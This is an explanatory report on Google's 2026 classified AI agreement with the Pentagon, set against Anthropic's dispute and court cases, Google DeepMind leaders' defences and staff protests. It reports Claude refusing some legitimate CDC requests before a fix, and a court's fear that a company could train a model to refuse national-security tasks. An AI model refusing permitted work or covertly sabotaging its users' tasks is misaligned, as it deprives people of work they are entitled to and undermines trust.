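American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two prohibitions.

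On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memo that ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Google was therefore likely to encounter the provision in any new agreement it negotiated.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken only the argument about weapons.

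Michael objected that Anthropic wanted to constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's dislike of the idea is understandable, since a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's approval. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

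On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Congress had created the power to make such designations in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems.

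### The court cases

The Pentagon had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Lin pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally designated the company. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

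On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin had found that Anthropic cannot access or alter a model once the Pentagon has it. The two findings are compatible, because a company could in principle train a model to refuse some tasks before delivering it.

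On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude. Vincent reported that Michael said in September that about 90% of the transition on classified systems was complete.

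Neither ruling entitles a supplier to a contract on its own terms, and even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. A company that refused to allow "any lawful use" could therefore expect to lose the work, and under the Washington ruling it might also face a designation. When Google signed, that court had already declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. Google also had an interest in the dispute because it was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. No public evidence shows that fear of similar treatment influenced Google, but its executives almost certainly knew of the risk.

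### What the agreement permits

Google signed the contract amendment on 27 April, Tom's Hardware reported. A Google spokesperson called the deal an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The November agreement may have been an earlier amendment to the July 2025 contract or a separate agreement, perhaps the one that put Gemini on GenAI.mil.

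The extension matters because the military uses classified networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, as Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) noted. "Any lawful government purpose" covers both, as well as the work of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

The phrase is broader than a defence contract needed. In February Hegseth had demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose "in defense of the Republic". The permission in Google's agreement, as reported, has no such qualifier, so it would presumably also cover a Pentagon office helping a civilian agency with a domestic task. The difference may be unintentional.

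### Why "should not" is probably not a ban

The Next Web gives the fullest version of the clause on surveillance and weapons. Under that clause, Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". After the mention of weapons, the clause adds the words "including target selection".

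Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this phrasing has no legal force. He thinks it signals that Google would not welcome such uses, but that the Pentagon could go ahead with them without breaching the contract. Contract drafters normally write "shall not" or "may not" for a prohibition, so that the other side can seek a remedy if someone ignores it. "Should not" usually expresses advice, and "not intended for" describes the supplier's intent. The clause might still help Google distance itself from a use that went wrong.

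Elsewhere, the agreement expressly allows Gemini to be used for lawful government purposes, which makes Bullock's reading more plausible. If an autonomous weapon is lawful, using Gemini in it is such a purpose. A firm prohibition could override that permission, but advice probably could not.

Bullock was commenting on phrases in a news report, whereas a court would read the whole contract. The unpublished parts could define these phrases or set consequences for ignoring them. But if Google had obtained a binding prohibition, it would have had a strong reason to say so when criticism began, and it has not done so in its public statements.

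Even if the clause were binding, it would allow a good deal. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The wording resembles the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, and Horowitz's example of a missile that finds its own target might well satisfy both the clause and the directive.

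The words "including target selection" seem to extend the clause beyond robots that fire by themselves to software that picks targets for somebody else to attack. But the clause applies only where human oversight is inadequate, and the Pentagon judges whether an officer's quick approval of each name on a list would be enough.

It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. Grammatically it can apply to both, in which case the agreement does not even discourage domestic mass surveillance if a person supervises it properly. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity.

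### What "lawful" leaves open

Neither American law nor any treaty bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy. The laws of war do apply, and they restrict how a weapon operates and what it attacks. For example, they require armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so it would be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon in a crowded town if it couldn't tell them apart. But they don't require a person to choose each target. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore approve a lethal autonomous weapon, and Google's agreement would then allow Gemini to support it.

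Surveillance is a harder case because American law does restrict spying on Americans. Amodei worried that those restrictions were written for a world without AI. Officials may lawfully hold many separate records about a person that reveal little individually, and before AI nobody had the time to combine such records for millions of people. A model could combine them into detailed profiles without anyone collecting new documents. If no law forbids combining the records this way, doing so is a lawful purpose.

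In the Pentagon's favour, tying the contract to the law leaves these decisions to Congress and the courts, which answer to the public in ways that Google does not. If Congress banned a use, the contract would stop permitting it, assuming "lawful" refers to the law at the time of use. But at the time of the deal, Axios described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI. Leaving the matter to Congress is a weak safeguard until it acts, and on a secret network the government's own lawyers will usually be the only people able to judge whether a use is lawful.

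### No veto for Google

Google also accepted that the agreement gives it no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This wording looks like a response to the Anthropic dispute. In February, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

A government can reasonably insist that a software company not decide whether an attack goes ahead, and Anthropic did not dispute this. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. A general restriction on use differs from a veto because both sides agree to it in advance and it applies to every operation. As far as the reported terms show, Google gave up any veto and obtained only advisory language on autonomous weapons. It could have given up the veto and still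 insisted that Gemini must not direct such weapons.

The word "lawful" could in theory let Google object to an illegal operation, but Google would first have to find out about it, which it generally couldn't do on an air-gapped network. Press accounts don't mention whether Google may end the agreement early if it objects to how the Pentagon uses Gemini.

### Safety settings on request

Google must help the government adjust Gemini's safety settings when asked, but it is unclear how far this duty extends. The Decoder refers to filters. If the duty covers only filters, it may change little, because customers already control most of them. If it also covers refusals trained into the model, Google's engineers might have to produce a version that complies more readily with military requests. That would involve Google more closely in how the Pentagon uses Gemini than providing access would.

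There can be good reasons to change what a model refuses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest malice or negligence. A military planner could meet similar refusals in legitimate work. The concern about Google's agreement is that the government reportedly decides which adjustments to request, and no account mentions any grounds on which Google may refuse.

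### How the three companies' terms compare

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed". Biddle reported that OpenAI says its signed contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions".

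In the table, an asterisk marks terms known only from press reports. The Anthropic column describes the terms that the Pentagon refused to continue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military and intelligence work | Any lawful purpose* | Any lawful government purpose* |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Prohibited, according to OpenAI | "Should not", possibly only without appropriate human oversight* |
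| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited if lethal | Prohibited, according to OpenAI | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight and control* |
| Control of safety measures | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter it after delivery | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request* |
| Best available evidence | Court findings | Company statements and a partly redacted contract | Press reports and a short company statement |

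On this evidence, Google's terms are the most permissive of the three, and Axios described them as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The gap between Google and OpenAI is less certain than the table may suggest, because the strongest claims about OpenAI's contract come from OpenAI itself. The Intercept obtained the February amendment, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". This might let the engineers notice misuse, or it might only make the system more useful in war.

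Biddle found no oversight section in the Google documents released so far. But the government had not yet released Google's agreement for classified networks, so this doesn't show that the agreement lacks one.

Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, doubts that any of the companies' limits mean much. She points out that the 2025 contracts with all four suppliers, including Anthropic, list "autonomous systems" among the problems their models should help address. But that phrase alone doesn't contradict a ban on autonomous weapons, because it could also refer to a cargo drone or a program that repairs computer networks.

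Anthropic's stricter terms were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce its policy by technical means. The terms also did not rule out helping to choose targets. Biddle notes that in March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. When a journalist asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Google would be in much the same position. A binding prohibition would still have given Google grounds to complain, or perhaps to end the contract, if a misuse came to light.

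### The announcement of 1 May and later disclosures

On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The announcement officially confirmed that the deal existed, but did not confirm the terms The Information had described.

With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily do without a company that insists on limits. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said when the Google deal became public that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority, and Michael has since called the earlier reliance on Anthropic a mistake. A company might conclude that refusing achieves nothing, since a competitor will do the work. But that could also mean refusing would do little harm to national security, which makes it harder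 to argue that Google had a duty to accept.

No amendment to Google's agreement appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Intercept's lawsuit may lead to the release of the text, probably with redactions.

### Google's defence of the terms

A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo in a statement that the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI laboratories and cloud companies supporting national security. The spokesperson said Google applies its expertise to logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the protection of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said Google still supports a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

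The agreement does not limit the Pentagon to the kinds of work in the examples. The examples probably reflect what most military users want from Gemini, and few people would object to most of them. If Google had only logistics and translation in mind, it could have limited the contract to those uses, although the Pentagon would presumably have refused.

Google's appeal to a consensus is less convincing. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had broken with a supplier because the Pentagon would not accept binding limits on these two uses. The two sides plainly disagreed about whether a contract should forbid badly supervised autonomous weapons, though both may consider such weapons undesirable. Google's statement expresses the view the Pentagon was willing to accept.

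### The drone-swarm contest

Google turned down one weapons-related project that year, the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest. The contest was for software that would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones. Google advanced in the contest, then told the government on 11 February 2026 that it would not continue. Bloomberg revealed the withdrawal on the day the classified agreement became news, so some coverage treated the two as a single decision. Google had withdrawn about eleven weeks before it signed the agreement.

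Google officially attributed the decision to a lack of "resourcing". Records that Bloomberg reviewed show the decision followed an internal ethics review. Both explanations may be true, since managers are less likely to find staff for a project that reviewers dislike. The sequence suggests the review mattered, but doesn't prove that the reviewers rejected the project or had the power to.

The episode is still fairly good evidence that Google kept some ethics review for military projects after dropping its weapons ban in 2025, and that the review could at least contribute to a refusal. It is much weaker evidence of which military work Google will refuse. The Next Web infers that Google will sell general-purpose models to the military but won't build systems designed for weapons. That fits both decisions and the distinction Hassabis and Manyika drew in 2025 between custom research and widely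 available technology. But Google has not published such a rule, and its entry into the contest suggests that nobody applied one at the start.

Google also has not disclosed whether the same reviewers examined the classified agreement. If they did, they may have approved it because Google would be providing access to a model it already sells rather than designing anything for a weapon. But turning speech into instructions is an ordinary task for a model like Gemini, and the reported terms do not stop the Pentagon from using it on a classified network to develop the kind of drone control that Google declined to build.

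## How have Google DeepMind's leaders justified the change?

Hassabis has made most of the public case for letting armed forces use the lab's technology. In February 2025, days after he and James Manyika announced the end of Google's weapons ban, he defended the decision in an interview with Axios at a Paris summit (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*). He discussed it again that April in his interview with Perrigo, and in January 2026 at a staff meeting where Tom Lue, the lab's vice president of global affairs, also spoke. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote to staff on 28 April 2026, the day after Google signed the classified agreement.

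In March, Business Insider reported on the January meeting from a recording. Outlets that relayed its report disagree about who told staff that Google was "leaning more" into national security work. TechSpot attributes the remark to Lue, and Claw Times attributes it to Hassabis. Both describe Hassabis as comfortable with the company's position.

Of these statements, only Walker's came after the classified agreement. Hassabis was defending a general change of policy and does not appear to have publicly defended the terms of that agreement. Some of his arguments are good reasons to work with governments but much weaker reasons to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

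### Democracies are under threat

When they announced the new principles, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI. Hassabis then told Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat". He told Perrigo that the world had become much more dangerous and that no one could assume democratic values would win. At the January meeting he said it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times.

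The premise is reasonable, since someone could have sincerely believed in 2014 that an AI lab should stay away from armies and changed their mind after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hassabis did not name particular threats, but they were already obvious.

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, the research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon deal, accepts the premise for the sake of argument but says the conclusion doesn't follow, because Google could supply AI for uses that help democracies defend themselves and refuse other uses. Turner drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules to show how. They allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis, but required human control over each attack and prohibited using bulk data to profile people who were not already under investigation.

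By April 2026, however, the Pentagon was not offering contracts of that kind. Turner concedes that it would have rejected the proposal, and thinks Google should then have walked away. Whether that would have left democracies worse off depends on how much Gemini adds to the models the Pentagon could already get from OpenAI and xAI. Hassabis has not publicly tried to show that it adds a lot.

An elected government can also use AI in ways that damage democracy. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies may already buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. Letting the Pentagon do this to Americans would not deter a hostile state. The argument from threats to democracy therefore supports helping with air defence or intelligence on a foreign army, but it gives Google no reason to accept weak wording on domestic surveillance.

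Hassabis has also worried about the competition this argument invokes. At the Paris summit he said rules for advanced AI had to be international, because "otherwise you'll get nations competing", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. A leading company that drops its limits because of global competition makes that competition slightly harder to restrain. In his defence, Google kept its weapons ban for more than six years and no treaty on autonomous weapons followed.

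He also gave Perrigo an ordinary business reason, which has little to do with defending democracy. He said that working with governments allows the lab to work with other regulated industries, such as banking and health care. He did not explain the connection, but banks may well be reassured when a supplier meets government security standards.

### Capable models are already widely available

Hassabis justified the change to Axios by saying that companies like Google and OpenAI no longer had large language models to themselves. He mentioned Chinese and Western models, both proprietary and open source, and called much of the technology "commoditized". ("Open source" here loosely means that anyone can download and run the model.) He conceded to Perrigo that the open models might not quite match the best proprietary ones, but said they were "pretty good" and that anyone could use them for anything.

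Walker used the same argument to defend the Pentagon deal. He told staff that all governments already had access to open-source AI, including for national security, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*.

The facts largely support Hassabis and Walker. In August 2026, Nolan reported that Google's strongest released model ranked behind models from several American companies and one or two Chinese labs on an index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. Google has released newer models since, but an army it turned away that summer would have had alternatives.

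This argument is hard to combine at full strength with the previous one, because if the Pentagon would lose almost nothing without Gemini, then selling it barely helps democracies. Google could answer that a military is safer with several good suppliers than with one, which is also the Pentagon's view. That benefit is real but modest, and the Pentagon had other suppliers by April 2026.

The fact that somebody else would supply the software also doesn't settle whether signatories of the 2018 pledge may supply it. Someone who has promised not to sell cigarettes to children isn't released from the promise because the shop next door sells them. The signatories likewise made a promise about their own conduct, which was not to support lethal autonomous weapons, rather than a promise to keep such weapons from existing.

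In the same interview with Perrigo, Hassabis said that companies must restrict access by bad actors, from individuals up to "rogue nations", so he thinks it matters who gets powerful AI. His argument therefore also depends on the Pentagon using Gemini responsibly, and the existence of other models is not evidence that it will.

Google's agreement reportedly obliges it to help adjust Gemini's safety settings when the government asks. A military that downloads an open model gets no such help from the company that made it.

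### Walker's appeal to precedent

Walker also wrote in his message that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days", and he listed earlier classified projects on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and health care for veterans. He added that the company's approach to military AI matched that of "other major AI labs".

Walker's examples are a poor precedent for the new agreement. They resemble the government work that Google said in 2018 it would continue alongside its weapons ban, which suggests that Google could do a lot of work for the military while keeping the ban. DeepMind's history also differs from Google's because of the 2014 condition.

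The comparison with other labs is accurate for OpenAI and xAI, which had both accepted "any lawful use" in some form, but it omits Anthropic, which had refused. It also makes Google's terms sound more typical than they seem to be. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that, on the available evidence, Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

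Walker did tell staff that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That is close to the contract's advisory wording and has the same weakness. A Google DeepMind researcher also complained to Nolan that management had never clearly told staff about the deal. The researcher said the closest it came was a memo on responsible AI and military partnerships, presumably Walker's, which did not explicitly acknowledge that an agreement existed.

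### A duty to help where the lab is best

Hassabis told Axios that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited and capable of helping". His examples were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. He hoped research could move defensive capabilities ahead of offensive ones. Two months later he told Perrigo that such work was "actually a moral duty" because the lab was the best in the world at it. According to Claw Times, Lue told staff in January 2026 that Google was discussing both subjects with governments.

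Within its limits, this is the leaders' most persuasive argument. If the lab can help a country detect a dangerous pathogen early, people could die if it refuses because the customer is a defence ministry. The lab also has unusual expertise in biology. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

But Google could have done this work without dropping its weapons ban. The 2018 principles listed cybersecurity as an area where Google would keep helping armed forces, and they did not rule out protecting people from disease. The duty conflicts more seriously with the 2014 condition, which, as Hassabis described it, had no exception for defensive uses. He could have said openly that the condition was too broad and that he now regretted it, but he doesn't seem to have done so.

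The duty does not extend to general-purpose access for any lawful use. Google is one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, so it is not uniquely able to provide such access. Most of the documented uses have little to do with cyber defence. When Business Insider asked in March about the lab's Pentagon work, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post about tools for drafting documents and planning projects. The agreement also covers attack, not only defence. A model that finds a software flaw helps people exploit it as well as repair it, and the military may lawfully conduct some cyberattacks.

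Hassabis might accept much of this. When he spoke to Perrigo, he mentioned unique ability only in relation to "bespoke" work, meaning projects the lab designs for a particular customer, which he contrasted with commoditized technology. He would presumably defend the general sale of Gemini by saying that similar models are widely available, and defend custom projects as a duty. Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest fits this distinction.

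The leaders' arguments are harder to apply to the promise to adjust Gemini's safety settings. If the Pentagon asked Google to retrain Gemini to refuse fewer military requests, Google's engineers would be doing custom work for whatever lawful purpose the Pentagon had in mind. Neither the wide availability of other models nor a duty to defend against cyber and biological attacks would justify that work.

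### The claim that the principles have not changed

Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 contract for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he answered. He said that "we've updated things recently" because of geopolitical uncertainty, and a few sentences later that "Nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental thing had always been to weigh up the benefits, which had to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". He added that the commitments to international law and human rights were "all still in there".

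He had given Axios a similar assurance in February: "Our values and our intent has not changed". Lue told staff in 2026 that the "north star" for judging defence work was whether the benefits substantially exceeded the risks.

The 2018 text partly supports Hassabis, since it contained almost the same test. But it also excluded weapons and some surveillance, however great the benefits. Google has removed those exclusions, so "nothing's changed" is wrong as a description of its published principles.

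Hassabis may instead have meant that the underlying values had not changed. On that reading, Google banned weapons in 2018 because it judged that the harms outweighed the benefits, and it lifted the ban because that balance had shifted. This is coherent and would explain how he could mention an update and deny a change in the same answer. But it doesn't tell employees what the lab will refuse to do, because the values could also stay "unchanged" through any later revision.

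Turner objects that a test of benefits against harms isn't a principle, because a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. That definition is too strict. A rule that benefits must be much greater than harms does exclude some projects, and a company can be caught applying it dishonestly. But Turner is right that the test can't replace the exclusions Google removed, which were meant to settle some questions before money or political pressure favored one answer.

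Google also needs information to apply the test. Turner asks how it can weigh the benefits and harms of the classified agreement if it can't know which lawful purposes Gemini will be used for. Google might be able to judge the agreement as a whole, as a truck manufacturer can decide to supply an army without asking about every journey. But it would still need at least a rough idea of how likely Gemini is to contribute to a mistaken strike or to the profiling of innocent people.

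Google probably does not have a reliable estimate. The Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said there were "huge risks" because the company was offering general-purpose models that it had not specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. Google also could not easily correct a bad estimate later, since it would seldom learn what had happened on an air-gapped network. Hassabis called the test "a high bar", but Google has not published any assessment showing that the Pentagon agreement met it.

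### Judgment instead of fixed rules

Hassabis told Axios that he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and people in senior positions to think through "those tricky tradeoffs". Lue told staff there was a "robust process" for checking defence partnerships against the AI Principles.

Hassabis prefers judgment to rules. He told his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, in remarks Turner quotes, that it is unrealistic to write "bright‑line principles years in advance" because the people writing them will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He also thought a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

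This argument has some merit. The 2014 condition, as Hassabis described it, would have stopped a military hospital from using Gemini to schedule appointments, with no benefit to anyone. Even Turner credits Google for the ethics review that preceded its withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest.

The classified agreement, however, leaves Google with very few cases to judge. Google made one decision in April 2026, and the Pentagon makes the later decisions about how to use the model. If nobody can draw the right lines years in advance, that is also a reason to be wary of permitting every lawful use in advance. To judge uses as they arose, Google would need to know about them and be able to refuse them, but under the reported terms it has no veto.

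Turner adds that when a critical decision has to be made, a senior person is under the same pressure as a board but has worse incentives, such as company shares and friendships with colleagues, and outsiders see even less of what happens. Hassabis could answer that an executive usually knows more than a board member and can act sooner. Neither has much evidence, because Google's deliberations are private.

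Turner tried the lab's process, sending Hassabis the proposed terms on 1 April 2026, including an advisory panel of senior staff to review defence contracts. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate them. By Turner's account, the two sent no evaluation before Google signed, and people who worked for them said an answer would take months. Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate reason. In March, senior managers had also told Turner not to worry, because the leadership shared these concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. If that account is accurate, people well placed to judge the leadership's intentions misjudged them only weeks before Google signed.

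Hassabis wants some rules from outside the company. In July 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to oversee the most advanced AI labs, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Unlike a promise made inside Google, such a body would also bind Google's competitors. But it would be badly placed to limit military use, because it would belong to the same government that is buying the AI. Mowshowitz sees "a cautionary tale" in what happened after Hassabis attached conditions to the sale of DeepMind.

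### What Hassabis has said about the two promises

Hassabis told Axios in February 2025 that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. "I've been on record saying I don't think we should have" them, he said, "but some countries are building them", which was "just a reality". He may have been thinking of the 2018 pledge when he said "on record", but Axios does not quote him mentioning it. When he signed that pledge, he promised not to support the weapons. His answer falls short of that promise, because someone can oppose a weapon in principle while running a lab whose model helps to build it.

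When he called other countries' weapons a reality, he may have meant that democracies would have to respond in kind, or only that his own view had not prevailed.

Hassabis has come closest to addressing the 2014 condition in his exchange with Perrigo. When Perrigo asked about the 2014 contract, Hassabis talked mostly about principles that Google published in 2018. He did not say whether the condition had expired, whether the merger with Google Brain had ended it, or whether he had agreed to release Google from it.

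He does not appear to have addressed either promise directly since Google began selling Gemini to armed forces. The pledge's text and signatories are public, so confidentiality can't explain his silence about it, though it might explain his silence about the unpublished contract.

Some people suspect that Hassabis privately disliked the classified agreement. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) reports that Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog The Midas Project, saw "many signs" that both Hassabis and Dean may have opposed it. The public evidence about Hassabis suggests otherwise, at least up to January 2026, when he told staff he was "very comfortable" with the lab's approach. He could have supported defence work in general and still objected to the terms of this agreement, but he has not said so publicly.

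### Legg, Suleyman and Dean

Neither of DeepMind's other two founders appears to have commented publicly on the Pentagon agreement or on how he interprets the pledge. Shane Legg is still the lab's chief AGI scientist. Mustafa Suleyman has no responsibility for Gemini, but he is in a similar position at Microsoft, which Nolan lists among the companies that accepted comparable Pentagon terms.

Hassabis told Mallaby that abandoning the negotiations for binding governance was part of "growing up" for him, "and maybe for Mustafa, too". The remark about Mustafa Suleyman is Hassabis's opinion, and it concerns AI safety rather than weapons. People who were silent in public may also have acted in private. Turner learned that one senior person, unnamed in the essay, was working hard to stop the Google deal.

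Jeff Dean was much more outspoken. In February 2026, the same month he shared the pledge again, he wrote on X that mass surveillance discourages free expression and "violates the Fourth Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that protects people from unreasonable searches. He added that surveillance systems were prone to misuse for political or discriminatory purposes.

In March Dean signed an amicus brief, a court filing by outsiders, supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The signatories, who included other researchers from Google and OpenAI, wrote as professionals who knew what these systems "can and cannot do". They warned about the stakes when companies and governments deployed AI faster than law and ethics could keep up. According to Turner, Dean was the only Google executive who acted publicly.

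Dean was criticising the government's treatment of Anthropic and certain uses of AI. He does not appear to have publicly criticised Google's agreement, before or after it signed. Turner had lunch with him on 17 March and hoped he would threaten to resign if the deal went ahead. In Transformer, Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the agreement would probably contain at least some binding provisions.

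This inference is weak, because Turner accepts elsewhere that the Pentagon would have rejected binding limits, so a threat from Dean could not easily have added any to the contract. It might have persuaded Pichai to abandon the deal, as Turner hoped, but Pichai might also have decided to risk losing Dean. The terms of the agreement are consistent with Dean having fought hard and lost, or having said very little.

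### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would become the lab's chairman and that Dean would leave the company. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* that Hassabis told staff AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted to hand over daily operations to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". None of the published passages from their memos mentions military contracts.

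Commercial pressure explains Hassabis's move fairly well. Google did not attribute the move to late models, but a source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. An engineer at the lab told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting from London to California and said the lab would keep its own leadership and autonomy over its research.

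Dean left to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate experiments in fields such as drug design and clean energy. Three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined him. Fortune (2026) reported that Pichai told staff Dean wanted "to try something new". Dean told the New York Times that, outside a public company, the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

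Johnston told Field that the Pentagon agreement may have contributed to both changes, and Mowshowitz thought Dean's departure might be related to it. A link is more plausible for Dean than for Hassabis, because Dean had publicly opposed the two uses that the agreement fails to forbid, and he left just over three months after Google signed it. But he left for a scientific venture that Alphabet is funding and supplying with computing power, which would be unusual for a resignation in protest. His remark about financial interests could refer partly to military contracts, but Axios understood him to mean freedom to pursue scientific discoveries.

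The departures weaken the case for relying on senior people's judgment rather than a published rule, which would have stayed in force until somebody changed it. Eighteen months after Hassabis said Google had the right people in senior positions, he had given up running the lab, and Dean, its best-known internal critic of military AI, had left.

Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change" and that his main focus was the plan for future Gemini models. He wanted the lab to work with "absolute intention and velocity". He does not appear to have spoken publicly about defence work since taking over. He co-wrote the 2022 post in which DeepMind said it would not pursue weapons, so employees could fairly ask whether he still agrees with it. In October, when two researchers' departures drew new attention to the Pentagon agreement, Google was still describing the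 oversight it says it applies to government work, according to EconoTimes.

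## What did staff object to, and what did their objections change?

Some of DeepMind's staff objected to military customers well before the Pentagon agreement. Since 2024, employees have tried two letters, a petition, a court brief, draft contract terms, resignations and a union. Google does not appear to have met any of their main demands, but the protests apparently made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on the company.

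### The 2024 letter

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter to the lab's leaders dated 16 May 2024, according to TIME, which saw a copy. They linked to TIME's report on the Israeli defence ministry's cloud contract, and to allegations that Israel's military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza. But they did not name any army, and they stressed that the letter was not about a particular conflict.

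The signatories wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, and to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology. They also wanted a new body to keep such users out in future. They cited Google's AI Principles, which still excluded weapons, and wrote that they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns.

Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers had to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Staff were objecting to what Google Cloud sold, not what DeepMind built, so her first point did not address their complaint. Her second point was more relevant, because the policy forbids using Google's products for violence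 that can cause death or injury. But that rule is an odd safeguard for sales to an army, whose work can include such violence. Google workers told TIME that the company had little insight into how governments used its cloud, so it might not be able to detect a breach.

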